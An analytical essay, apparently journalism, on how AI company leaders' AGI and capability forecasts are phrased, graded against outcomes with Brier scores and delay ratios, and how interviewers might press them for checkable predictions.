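A coarse report can work. Let the company say only "far" or "near", with a boundary at x. If the investor hears "far", she knows that t lies between 0 and x, so she invests x/2. If she hears "near", she invests (1 + x)/2. The company will use the words honestly only if, exactly at the boundary, it doesn't care which one it says. At that point it wants her to invest x + b, so x + b must lie halfway between her two possible investments:

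x + b = x/2 + 1/4, which gives x = 1/2 − 2b

The boundary has to be above 0, so two messages are possible only if b is below 1/4. With a larger bias, the investor ignores what the company says and always invests 0.5. With b = 0.1, the boundary is 0.3, so she learns only whether closeness is below or above 0.3. She invests 0.15 if it is below and 0.65 if it is above.

| True closeness | Investment the company wants | Distance from 0.15 ("far") | Distance from 0.65 ("near") | What it says |
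|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.45 | "Far" |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.35 | "Far" |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Either |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.15 | "Near" |
| 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.85 | 0.35 | "Near" |

A company at 0.2 would like to exaggerate a little, but the possible answers are so coarse that the only lie available would make the investor overshoot by more than the company wants. The company therefore answers honestly.

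More messages are possible if the bias, b, is smaller. By the formula in *Cheap Talk*, a Columbia lecture (Dean, 2017), a third message requires b below 1/12, and even a bias of 0.01 allows only seven messages. *Cheap Talk*, an MIT lecture (Wolitzky, 2024), shows that each interval is 4b wider than the one below it. With b = 0.1, "far" covers 30% of the scale and "near" the other 70%. If the model is roughly right, we should learn less from an AI company's claim that AGI is near than from its admission that AGI is far away.

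The company also loses when the investor can't trust exact numbers. Two messages cut her average squared error from 0.083 to 0.031. If she could trust exact numbers, her error would be zero, and the company's average loss would also fall by 0.031. So even a company that wants to exaggerate would, on average, gain from being able to prove what it says.

In the model, listeners can learn only so much, whatever words speakers choose. Dean remarks that the messages could just as well be the names of football teams. Musk's prediction of AGI "by year-end" may therefore contain no more information than another executive's "soon". But if predictions had no consequences for the speaker, no one would need to avoid exact dates, so an executive who carefully says "could" presumably expects somebody to check.

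The most important things the model leaves out are reputation and the chance to check claims later. It describes one conversation, whereas Altman will be giving interviews for years. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) reviews a version in which the speaker wants people to think he is honest. If he cares enough about that, he reveals everything he knows. The model also rules out hard evidence, such as an outside test result, and assumes that the company knows exactly how close AGI is. Real companies don't know this, and they talk to several audiences at once. A company may want investors to think AGI is near and regulators to think it is far off, and a vague statement lets each group interpret it the way they hope.

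Wolitzky also describes a case in which a speaker with a stake in the outcome can say something useful. A seller who has two goods and only wants to make a sale can credibly say which is better, because praising one means passing over the other. By the same logic, a company that wants everything to seem near may be more believable when it says AI will automate programming before biology than when it gives a date for either.

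### New terms for old promises

Companies have also changed the term they make predictions about. TIME quotes a January 2025 blog post in which Altman wrote that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI", and reports that the company was turning its attention to superintelligence. According to Windows Central, Altman suggested at the end of the year that AGI had already whooshed by, and offered a candidate definition of superintelligence as a system that could do a better job as US president, head of a major company or head of a very large laboratory than any person could, even with AI assistance.

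This definition is clearer than OpenAI's definition of AGI about whom the system has to beat. But it would be hard to test, because no country will make an AI system its president to find out, and voters disagree about which human presidents did a good job. The change also lets Altman make a new forecast without anyone having tested his old one. He had predicted that AGI would probably arrive before January 2029. If it has already arrived, that forecast came true and he can make another, as he did in February 2026, when he said AI could reach superintelligence within two years.

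A new term can also make a claim more precise. In its March 2025 submission to the White House, Anthropic listed the properties of "powerful AI" and said that it would arrive during the current administration, which is more definite than most statements about AGI. The Taipei Times (2025) was therefore unfair to this submission when it complained that people flirt with "AGI" and then retreat to more equivocal phrases such as "powerful AI".

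"Superintelligence" has since become less precise. In the autumn of 2026 Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". About a month later, Zuckerberg and Musk made the same switch on their companies' earnings calls, while the heads of Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet kept to "AI", according to Tom's Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as ‘superintelligence’*. If the word covers every chatbot, Meta already sells the superintelligence that Zuckerberg described as "in sight".

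OpenAI published two pieces about recursive self-improvement (RSI) on 6 September 2026, three days after welcoming the world to the AGI era. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) wrote of RSI, "I think it's their new AGI," and noted that one of the pieces didn't spell out the acronym.

He is partly right. Companies use the term RSI as loosely as they use AGI. Fortune (2026) describes it as AI designing and building the next generation of models "with little human intervention", while Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes systems "fully building their own successors". Siegler reports that OpenAI said earlier models played a significant role in supervising Astra's training, which a looser definition would already count as RSI.

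But RSI is easier to measure than AGI, because nobody has to decide which humans to compare the system with or whether it must be able to invent a genre of art. The company can count how many experiments people designed, how often they intervened, and how long the system worked between interventions, though only the company has those records. Outsiders can give a released model puzzles to solve, but they can't watch it build its successor. When a company makes claims about RSI instead of AGI, outsiders therefore lack the measurements they need to check them.

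RSI also has no history of missed dates, though Jack Clark and OpenAI have already set dates in 2028 for related milestones. The new term is an improvement if companies define it and give a date for it. A company that adopts it should still explain what happened to its AGI forecast.

### Telling the explanations apart

OpenAI once had a contractual reason to keep the definition of AGI vague. Goldman cites a Wired report that people at OpenAI debated whether publishing a paper on measuring AI progress could complicate the company's ability to declare AGI. Publishing such a measure might have weakened OpenAI's bargaining position with Microsoft. The Wired report is the most direct evidence that vagueness was useful to the company. But the contract can't be the main reason any more, because Brockman was still leaving the definition to his audience five months after the two companies dropped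 the AGI clause.

Timing also counts against one popular explanation for Altman's change of tone. Goldman links the retreat from AGI talk in the summer of 2025 to the disappointing launch of GPT-5 that August. Altman may well have talked about AGI less after the launch, but he had already called the term sloppy in January 2025, the same month he said OpenAI knew how to build AGI.

Sincere optimism is hard to distinguish from salesmanship because both lead companies to predict that AGI will arrive soon. Similarly, Sam Altman might call AGI a useless word because he doubts the term or because he wants to escape regulation. Collecting more of his public statements wouldn't show which reason is the real one.

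Private forecasts might show whether companies are as uncertain about timing as they claim. Tegmark thinks companies find it smarter to discuss AGI in private with their investors. If OpenAI's board papers contained dates and probabilities while its executives said "could" on podcasts, uncertainty would be a poor excuse for the vague answers. Equally vague board papers would make the executives' claim not to know much more believable. The exhibits released early in Musk's trial contained no such forecasts, and most were too old to show what OpenAI's leaders expect now.

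## How executives' dated predictions have turned out

Outsiders can rarely tell whether an executive believed his own prediction, but they can check whether it came true once its date has passed. Few of the predicted dates for AGI have passed, but three well-known predictions about what AI would soon do have reached their deadlines, one each from Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman. Each worded his prediction loosely enough that people can still argue about the result.

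### Amodei: AI will write 90% of the code

Amodei made his prediction in March 2025 at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, after its president asked him how AI would affect jobs. According to the transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said of a world in which AI writes 90% of the code, "I think we'll be there in three to six months." He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world where AI is writing essentially all ...". The first prediction was due by September 2025, but the second can't be proved wrong because he said only that it "may" happen.

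He didn't say whose code he meant, but the question was about jobs in general, so the natural reading is everyone's code. The Information read it that way in a column after the deadline. On that reading, he was clearly wrong. Thubron reports in *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written by AI* that Google put the AI-written share of its code at 50% in late 2025 and 75% in 2026. Airbnb's chief executive said 60%. Thubron warns that the companies count in different ways, but neither claimed 90%.

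Amodei defended a narrower claim. In the autumn of 2025 he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some companies it works with. Asked whether he meant all of Anthropic's code, Amodei said it was true of many teams but "not uniformly". *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, found this version probably false too. It estimated that Claude wrote about 50% of the code that Anthropic's staff merged into shared projects. The share came closer to 90% only if one also counted single-use scripts.

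Anthropic later explained in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its leaders' estimate of 90% or more included scripts and experimental code, and gave a stricter figure for lines merged into production.

| What was counted | AI's share | When |
|---|---|---|
| Merged code at Anthropic, Redwood's estimate | About 50% | October 2025 |
| Google's code | 50% | Late 2025 |
| Merged code at Anthropic, company figure | More than 80% | May 2026 |
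| "Contributions" to Anthropic's code, share-sale filing | More than 90% | September 2026 |

The last figure comes from the document that Anthropic filed with US regulators before selling shares. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that Anthropic doesn't define "contribution" in the filing and admits that no outsider has verified several of its operating figures. Another figure in the filing suggests that Anthropic may be counting more kinds of code than before. In June it reported that a typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter as in 2024. The filing puts the third-quarter average at more than 45 times the 2024 level, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. Output may have grown that fast in three months, but a looser definition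 would explain part of the jump and would also raise Claude's share.

Amodei therefore missed his deadline whether he meant the industry or his own company, though his prediction came true at Anthropic about a year late. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), a blog post by a sceptic who had saved the quotation expecting to laugh at it a year later, concluded that Amodei "wasn't exactly right" but had mostly been too facile, which seems fair.

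Writing 90% of the code also turned out to mean less than many listeners assumed. *How Anthropic's safety first approach won over big business* (Kahn, 2025) describes a study of 132 of Anthropic's engineers and researchers, who used Claude for about 60% of their work tasks. More than half of them said they could "fully delegate" at most 20% of their work. When Amodei made the prediction, he said that people would stay involved and listed things a programmer would still have to do, such as deciding on the overall design. Reports of the prediction mostly left that out, and Kahn writes that Amodei walked the prediction back when he later said he had always expected this.

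### Musk and Altman: the end of 2025

In an April 2024 interview on his social network X, Musk guessed that "we'll have AI that is smarter than any one" human being by the end of 2025, the journalist Chris Morris reports in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year* (2024).

Musk's prediction is hard to judge because "smarter" is so vague. If it means knowing more facts than any living person, chatbots had probably met the condition before he made the prediction. If it means being better than every person at every kind of thinking, he is wrong as long as someone still does better at a single task.

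The prediction failed on any reading that includes ordinary mental work. In the summer of 2025, Google DeepMind's best system scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal result that dozens of school pupils also achieve each year. At the end of 2025, the best score on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks such as adding page numbers to a document, was 72.6%. The smartest person alive would be expected to do better. jessicata, who grades AI predictions every year on the forum LessWrong, marked this one "mostly false" and added that the unevenness of AI's abilities made it hard to judge.

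In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous mathematics questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. If "smarter" means solving what no mathematician could, Musk's prediction came true nine months late. But in October, OpenAI's agents, working alone, still failed at about two thirds of research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Musk had meanwhile moved his date, saying during 2025 that an AI "smarter than any human at anything" might arrive that year and would otherwise come "next year for sure".

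Altman's prediction is the hardest of the three to grade. In a January 2025 blog post announcing that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, he wrote that in 2025 "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" and "materially change the output of companies". Again, the word "may" means the prediction can't be proved wrong. Even without it, the prediction would be hard to grade, because "the first" agents could mean a handful, and "companies" could mean two start-ups or most of the economy.

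A defender can point to a material change in how at least one company produces its software. Claude's share of merged code at Anthropic rose from the low single digits before the company launched its coding agent in February 2025 to about half by October. A critic can answer that few other companies had changed much. Kahn cites US census figures from late 2025 that put AI use at work at about 11% and falling. Even Anthropic's agents mostly worked under close direction. If an employee is someone who can take charge of a piece of work, agents joined Anthropic's workforce in 2026. Ghaffary reported that September, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, that Claude was leading 26% of the company's research and development, up from effectively nothing at the start of the year.

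In 2026, Altman told a conference in Sydney that OpenAI had been "roughly right on technological predictions and pretty wrong on the social and economic implications", Thubron reports in *Sam Altman is "delighted" his AI jobs apocalypse prediction was wrong*. He was talking about his warnings of mass job losses, but the description also fits his prediction about agents. OpenAI and its rivals had built agents by the date he predicted, but most employers had not yet reorganised around them.

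### Why two scorings disagree

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) graded all three predictions as missed. Its issue of 4 September 2026 listed 11 forecasts, of which five had been settled and one of those had come true. Seven weeks later, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reached a much more favorable conclusion about the previous 18 months. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, found AI company leaders too optimistic, but "only a little". He thinks someone who had read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

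The two mostly agree on the facts, and most of the gap comes from how each chose and graded predictions. The ledger logs "the loudest public predictions about AI", which tend to be the bold ones. jessicata, who found that most predictions about 2025 overestimated progress, warns of the same selection effect in her own collection. Quieter predictions from inside the companies did better. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected AI to be capable of "very small discoveries" in 2026, and by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of open mathematical problems. Including that forecast would have raised the ledger's hit rate from 20% to 33%, so a percentage based on five cases is weak evidence.

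Only three of the five predictions came from heads of AI companies. The one that came true was from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of those companies, who bet that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The fifth was from Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2016 that deep learning would obviously do better than radiologists within five years, so hospitals should stop training them. The ledger graded this prediction by employment, and the number of US radiologists rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. But Hinton had predicted how well AI would read scans, which the number of radiologists doesn't measure.

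Predictions in the ledger are also graded strictly by their deadlines, whereas Todd gives credit for being nearly right. If ten predictions with six-month deadlines all came true in the ninth month, a strict grader would report no hits, while Todd would call the forecasters slightly optimistic. Amodei's prediction is listed as a miss because it had not come true by September 2025. Todd's rule would extend his deadline from six months to 18, or until September 2026, the month for which Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 90% of contributions.

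A strict grade suits anyone who has to rely on a deadline, such as a customer who signs a contract. Todd's grade is more useful to a minister who wants to know roughly when to be ready. But his rule generously triples the time allowed, and he proposed it after seeing the results. He also has some stake in the answer, since he argued in March 2025 that AGI had a significant chance of arriving by 2030, and readers accused him of believing company hype. To his credit, he also graded his own forecasts and published the bad ones.

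### How outside forecasters did

Executives look better beside other forecasters, many of whom erred in the opposite direction. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people predicted about a year ahead how AI would do in 2025. Most had some professional or academic experience of AI, and half expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030. Todd reports results from a Forecasting Research Institute panel that compares AI experts, the general public and "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. Todd also reports the results of a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences answered questions about much more distant milestones.

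| Who | Question | Typical forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 421 respondents | Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| 421 respondents | Score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| 421 respondents | Score on Cybench, a hacking test, end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| 421 respondents | Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
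| Institute's panel | Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% | 5.7% |
| Institute's panel | Length of task AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Superforecasters | Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Over 1,000 researchers | AI solves a problem such as a Millennium Prize one | About 2054 | Solution published in September 2026 |

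The 421 respondents predicted AI test scores well, probably because they had a year of recent scores to extend and shared the industry's expectation of fast progress. They did worse on revenue and public opinion. They predicted half the actual revenue, and guessed that 2% of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did. The researchers had no trend to extend for a Millennium Prize problem, and their forecast was off by 28 years.

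Experts haven't always underestimated AI progress. Six years after a survey in which 352 researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged their overall view of progress "just right". The recent underestimates may therefore reflect an unusually fast two years rather than a permanent bias. Todd similarly excuses his own early forecasts by saying that at the beginning of 2025 it was unclear whether the previous year's faster progress would last, so he forecast progress between the old trend and the new one.

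Critics of the companies deserve the same scrutiny. Gary Marcus correctly predicted that no system would complete more than four of ten hard tasks by the end of 2025. But he also dismissed Eric Schmidt's forecast of rapid progress in mathematics as "pure fantasy", and Todd counts that forecast among the few that turned out right.

### The Brier score

"Hit" and "miss" are poor grades for a forecast, because they ignore how sure the speaker was. The Brier score takes that into account. If q is the probability someone gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, then

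score = (q − o)²

Lower scores are better. A person who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.81 if it doesn't happen and 0.01 if it does. Someone who gives it 50% scores 0.25 either way.

The score also rewards honesty. Suppose an executive privately believes that the chance is p but announces q. On average he should expect a score of

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

An executive gets his best expected Brier score, where lower is better, by announcing the probability he believes. If he thinks the chance is 50% but says 90% to impress investors, he raises his expected score from 0.25 to 0.41. He can't reduce the original 0.25, which comes from the uncertainty itself.

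The formula can't be applied directly to "I think we'll be there in three to six months", because the statement gives no probability to use as q. Redwood assumed that Amodei saw an even chance of success by the middle of his range, and calculated that this would mean about 65% by the end of it, for a score of 0.42. A sympathetic reader could say he meant 55%, for a score of 0.30, and a critic could say 90%, for 0.81. A prediction that something "may" happen is too vague even to guess a probability from.

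He could have given a probability, as he had minutes earlier at the same event, when he said he was "maybe 70 or 80 percent" confident that AI would match Nobel Prize winners across many fields within two to four years. If we take that as 75%, his Brier score in March 2029 will be 0.06 if the prediction came true and 0.56 if it didn't, provided that people can agree on what happened.

Stating forecasts as probabilities doesn't make them accurate, but it lets readers identify the poor ones. Respondents in Epoch AI's review estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its official rating of several dangers during 2025. Their median answers were 60% for cyberattacks, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for help with biological and similar weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The Brier scores for these medians, where lower is better, are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49. Their average of 0.26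 is slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. A fourth question, about persuasion, couldn't be scored because OpenAI dropped the category.

People also tend to be overconfident. In *AI forecasting retrospective*, Carlini (2025) asked readers of his website for ranges that they were 90% certain would contain the right answer. On one question, about a programming contest, the ranges were so narrow and so far apart that he could tell two years before the answer was due that at most half of them could be correct. Executives who published ranges could be checked in the same way, which may be one reason so few do.

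### The delay ratio

For a prediction with a date but no probability, a cruder measure is the delay ratio, which is the time the event took divided by the time the speaker allowed. A ratio of 1 means the event happened on the due date, 2 means it took twice as long as predicted, and anything below 1 means it came early. The table uses the latest date each speaker gave, which favours the speaker. For the institute's panel, we assume members answered in August 2025, when Todd joined.

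| Prediction | What counts as coming true | Time allowed | Time taken | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 90% of code | Merged code at Anthropic | 6 months | 14 to 18 months | 2.3 to 3 |
| Altman, agents at work | Agents write much of one company's code | 12 months | 12 months or less | 1 or less |
| Altman, agents at work | Agents lead a quarter of one company's research | 12 months | 20 months | 1.7 |
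| Musk, smarter than anyone | AI solves a Millennium Prize problem | 21 months | 29 months | 1.4 |
| Musk, smarter than anyone | AI is better at all mental work | 21 months | Over 30 months | Above 1.4 |
| Institute's panel | Three-hour tasks at 80% reliability | 16 months | 8 months | 0.5 |
| 1,000 researchers | AI solves a Millennium Prize problem | 29 years | 21 months | 0.06 |

The range for Amodei assumes that Claude passed 90% between May and September 2026 and that the filing counts merged code. If he meant the whole industry, his prediction hasn't come true yet. The ratio for any such prediction has only a lower limit, which rises every month.

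The measure depends on what one counts, as the two entries for Altman show, and it penalizes delays more heavily when the deadline was short. A one-month prediction that runs a month late gets a ratio of 2, while a ten-year prediction that runs a year late gets 1.1. The measure also doesn't account for how confident the forecaster was. But it puts executives and outsiders on the same scale. The settled ratios for the three executives run from about 1 to 3, which matches Todd's rule. The researchers expected their milestone to take about 17 times as long as it did, a far bigger error than Amodei's.

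Whether some predictions came true depends on how reliable the models have to be. Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted in 2025 that models would work autonomously for an eight-hour day by mid-2026. Anthropic reports that by spring 2026 its models could complete tasks that take a person 12 hours, with a 50% success rate. By that measure, the models passed his mark ahead of schedule. At 80% reliability, the best systems had reached only about three hours by April.

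### How far to trust the current dates

This record gives some reason to take company leaders seriously when they predict what their own systems will do in the coming months. They see the results first, and in the cases above their predictions took at most three times as long as they said to come true. Someone who ignored them in 2025 and relied on published researchers would have been much less prepared for what AI can do today.

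The case for trusting their dates for AGI is far weaker. Of the three expired predictions, only Musk's was about anything like AGI, and it failed. Good forecasts of test scores don't show whose AGI dates are right, because among the 421 respondents, those who expected machines to outdo human workers by 2030 predicted the scores no better than those who expected it later. Predictions about jobs, adoption and the economy deserve even less trust, as Altman admits.

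How much to discount a forecast depends on whether errors grow with its length. If they do, and Todd's factor of one to three holds over several years, then the two to three years that Demis Hassabis gave in October 2026 become two to nine, and AGI by his definition would arrive between 2028 and 2035. Amodei, however, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI had progressed about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two". If that margin applies to forecasts of any length, Hassabis's latest date moves only to 2031. But a year or two is also longer than the three to six months covered by Amodei's forecast of the share of code written by AI, so by his own account he could not predict it that precisely.

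Amodei's handling of the missed deadline is more worrying than the miss. He called the prediction "absolutely true" when it was probably false, then qualified it without clearly correcting it. Redwood feared that Anthropic would be just as slow to admit a mistake about its larger forecast, powerful AI by early 2027. That date is a few months away, and Anthropic hasn't said what test would show the forecast was wrong.

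## What journalists can ask and how they can keep score

Journalists can ask Anthropic what test would show that its forecast was wrong. They can't force the company to answer, but they decide what to ask and in what order, and they can publish the questions that an executive left unanswered.

### Five questions and a date in the diary

An interviewer should settle the definition of AGI before asking for a date. An executive who names 2029 first can later choose a definition that makes the date easy to defend. The interviewer could open by asking, "Whose definition are you using, and what can't your best system do yet that an AGI could?" If the guest dislikes the term, the interviewer can ask about something narrower. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, Tyler Cowen asked Altman when AI would mostly run divisions of a company.

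Next, the interviewer can ask for the dates by which the guest thinks AGI has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. People who think about the subject can answer this. For example, jessicata quotes the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2025 gave AGI a 75% chance by the end of 2028 and gave other probabilities for other years. He also defined AGI as AI that can replace people at lower cost in most jobs, with jobs weighted by the power they carry.

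Executives often come close to giving a number. Altman told a German newspaper that he would be "very surprised" if there were no "extraordinarily capable models that do things that we ourselves cannot do" by 2030, according to Fortune (2025). The reporter could have asked whether "very surprised" meant one chance in ten or one in a hundred. She could also have asked which things he meant, because computers already do calculations that people can't.

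Fourth, the interviewer should ask what the guest would have to see, and by when, to admit he was wrong. If he gives AGI a 90% chance of arriving by 2045, he should also name something he expects by the end of 2027, while people still remember the interview. Finally, the interviewer should ask who outside the company could judge the result, and whether the guest would accept that person's verdict.

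She should then tell him when she will ask again. In August 2026, for example, Altman said that OpenAI would have a system he considered AGI before the end of the year. He said this in interviews for Heath's TIME article *Inside OpenAI's Reboot* (2026), according to Infobae's *Qué es la inteligencia artificial general* (2026). On 4 January 2027, the first Monday after the deadline, any reporter can ask him whether OpenAI has such a system. But because the forecast depends on what Altman considers AGI, his answer will mainly show whether he is willing to use the word. It would be better to ask him this month which capability he is waiting for. Infobae reports that he considers the ability to invent new things especially close to AGI, so a reporter could ask him to name the most important thing OpenAI's models have invented and say whether it is enough for him to call them AGI.

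The same article names Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, as the source of the claim that the company is 80% of the way to AGI, and notes that no scale exists for measuring this. A reporter could still ask Chen what his figure was a year earlier and what the remaining 20% consists of.

### What follow-up questions produced

Alex Kantrowitz, host of the Big Technology podcast, interviewed Altman for *Sam Altman on OpenAI’s Plan to Win* (Kantrowitz, 2025) and Hassabis a month later. He asked Altman about denying AGI while describing models that seemed to fit the definition. This was a good question because Altman could answer it only by revising one of his own statements. In the passage Windows Central quotes, Altman proposed treating AGI as past and defined superintelligence instead.

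Kantrowitz had asked about one undefined term and Altman defined another, which was progress, but the passage contains no date. Altman's definition includes running a major company better than any person could, even a person helped by AI. Since Altman runs OpenAI, an interviewer could ask him by what year he thinks there is a 50% chance that its board would be better off with an AI system in his job.

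In *Inside Google DeepMind’s AI Strategy*, Kantrowitz put Altman's proposal to Hassabis, who rejected it, gave his own demanding definition of AGI and said AGI was five to ten years away. Kantrowitz objected that a system meeting that definition would be superintelligent. Hassabis disagreed, because individual people such as Einstein had done the things it requires. He said superintelligence would go beyond human abilities, for example by thinking in 14 dimensions. The exchange made his definition much clearer by showing how he distinguishes AGI from superintelligence.

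The interview gave less attention to the date. Kantrowitz's next question was about an image generator, and Hassabis never had to say how likely he thought his range was. Later, in a discussion of whether AI was a financial bubble, Hassabis said there was maybe a question mark about timelines: "Is it two years or five years?" The longer of these was the shortest wait in the range he had given for AGI. He may have been talking about something broader, such as AI transforming the economy, but listeners can't know because Kantrowitz changed the subject to a documentary.

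With a file of old answers, an interviewer could also have asked Hassabis in January 2026 why he had become more cautious. Kantrowitz had already interviewed him a year earlier, for *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis* (Kantrowitz, 2025). According to jessicata, Hassabis said during 2025 that the ability to invent scientific hypotheses was a benchmark for AGI and was "probably like 3-5 years away", or between 2028 and 2030. In January 2026, his range for AGI began in 2031. His widely reported estimate in October 2026, two to three years, was roughly the same as his 2025 forecast.

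Following up with an interviewee after a few days can also help. Altman told Forbes that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it", and a few days later said he had meant this as "a spiritual statement, not a literal one", according to Techyes' *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*. He added that AGI would still take "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs". This is the most checkable part of the exchange, as long as someone asks him to list the breakthroughs so that reporters could tick them off.

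### Turning "2030 plus or minus a year" into a question

At Stanford in mid-2026, Hassabis said that AGI was only a few years away, "maybe like 2030 plus or minus a year". To make this prediction checkable, a reporter should first save the exact words, including "maybe", and where to find them. Marcus places them 27 minutes and 9 seconds into the recording.

The reporter then has to find out what "plus or minus a year" means. A physicist might use it for a range that has about a 68% chance of containing the answer, but most people use it more loosely. The table assumes that Hassabis's probabilities follow a bell curve centred on 1 July 2030, and shows how the forecast changes with the chance he gives to AGI arriving within a year of that date.

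| Chance that AGI arrives from mid-2029 to mid-2031 | 10% date | 90% date | Chance of no AGI by the end of 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | August 2028 | May 2032 | 16% |
| 68% | March 2029 | October 2031 | 7% |
| 90% | September 2029 | April 2031 | 0.7% |

If 2031 ends without AGI, Hassabis will have been slightly unlucky on the first reading of his range, but on the last reading the chance of that was about 1 in 150. Real forecasts of AGI usually leave more room for long delays than a bell curve does, which is another reason to ask for the three dates rather than calculate them. If AGI instead arrives in 2027, his range will have been too late.

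The definition is harder to pin down. Using the one Hassabis gave at Davos and his Einstein Test, a reporter could send him this draft:

*Will AGI exist by 31 December 2031? The answer is yes if one AI system has passed all three tests by then.*

- *Science: a copy trained only on material from before 1911 derives equations equivalent to general relativity in at least one of ten attempts, without hints.*
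- *Art: five of seven critics, named in advance, agree that the system has founded a new genre.*
- *Body: a robot that the system controls beats a national champion in two of three sports, which the judges choose a month before.*
- *Judges: Hassabis picks one, Gary Marcus picks one, and those two pick a third. They publish their verdict by 30 June 2032.*
- *If nobody has run the tests by the deadline, the answer is no.*

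Without the last rule, a company could avoid a bad result by never running the tests. The draft still has problems. A copy that knows nothing after 1911 is not quite the same system as one that knows modern art, so "one system" has to mean one design. The art test may be unworkable, since critics mocked the first Impressionists and might also mock good art made by an AI system. The reporter could drop that test, but she would then have to say that the question covers only part of Hassabis's definition.

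Hassabis would probably object to parts of the draft. If he thinks ten attempts are too few, the reporter can change the number and ask him again for a probability. Even if he rejects the whole draft, the reporter will learn more about what he means by AGI from his reasons than from another date.

### Reporting an evasive answer

Suppose Hassabis gives this invented reply, "I wouldn't get hung up on one test, but we're on track, and I'd be surprised if it took much longer than that." The headline "Hassabis confirms AGI by 2031" would be false. An accurate report might read: "Hassabis said he would be surprised if AGI took much longer than 2031. We asked him how likely he thought that date was and what result would prove him wrong. He answered neither question."

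That version includes no guess about his motives, and "answered neither question" is true whether he was dodging or rambling. If the interview ended before the reporter could ask, she should say so, because readers will otherwise assume he avoided the question.

Headlines have overstated what Altman said about AGI. He proposed that people agree to treat AGI as already past, and Windows Central wrote in its headline that he "claims" it might have already gone by. He also said OpenAI would have a system he considered AGI by the end of 2026. AInauten, summarising another site's post, turned this into a plan to release one, under the headline *OpenAI Plans to Release Astra AGI System by the End Of 2026*. Outsiders can test a released system but not an internal one, so the headline made his prediction seem easier to check than it is.

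### Asking about plans

An executive who won't give a probability may still talk about what his company is buying. Hassabis recommended this kind of evidence to Kantrowitz when he called competitors' moves into advertising "tells" and asked why a company that thought AGI was around the corner would bother with ads. Kantrowitz applied the test to Google, saying he had read that it had told advertisers to expect ads in its Gemini chatbot in 2026. Hassabis replied that Google had "no current plans" and that this was all he could say.

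Advertising is a weak tell, though. A company that expects AGI in 2030 still has to pay for its chips in 2027.

Computing contracts are larger, but also ambiguous. Altman told Kantrowitz that OpenAI would spend $1.4 trillion on data centres "over a long period of time", according to Hiner's *Altman on OpenAI's IPO, jobs, AGI and GPT-6*. Suppose AGI would earn OpenAI $10 trillion from this investment and the data centres would be worthless without it. The spending would then make sense if the chance of AGI were above 14%, and a lower chance would be enough if the data centres could also earn money from ordinary chatbots. A huge contract therefore doesn't show that the buyer thinks AGI is likely.

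OpenAI has other uses for the computing power. Greg Brockman told Kantrowitz in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that the company wouldn't have enough for its two top priorities, a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems. A small order can also mislead, because shortages may lead a company to buy less than its forecast would justify. Hassabis told Albergotti (2026) in *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* that shortages of parts such as high-bandwidth memory were holding the industry back.

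Specific questions help more than broad ones. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*, the interviewer asked for the "grand unifying theory" behind OpenAI's deals, and Altman began by saying the company was trying to build very capable AI, AGI and superintelligence. A reporter could instead ask, "Which of these contracts would you not have signed if you expected AGI in 2040?" or ask how much OpenAI must pay each year even if progress stalls.

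A journalist could ask in which year the company's budget assumes that it will need fewer researchers. The answer would reveal something about the company's expectations, though it may keep hiring because its rivals do. Internal targets are usually secret unless an employee leaks them, and the law protects only some employees who leak them. Because these targets also tend to be ambitious, an executive who mentions one should have to say what share of last year's targets his teams met on time.

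### Bets

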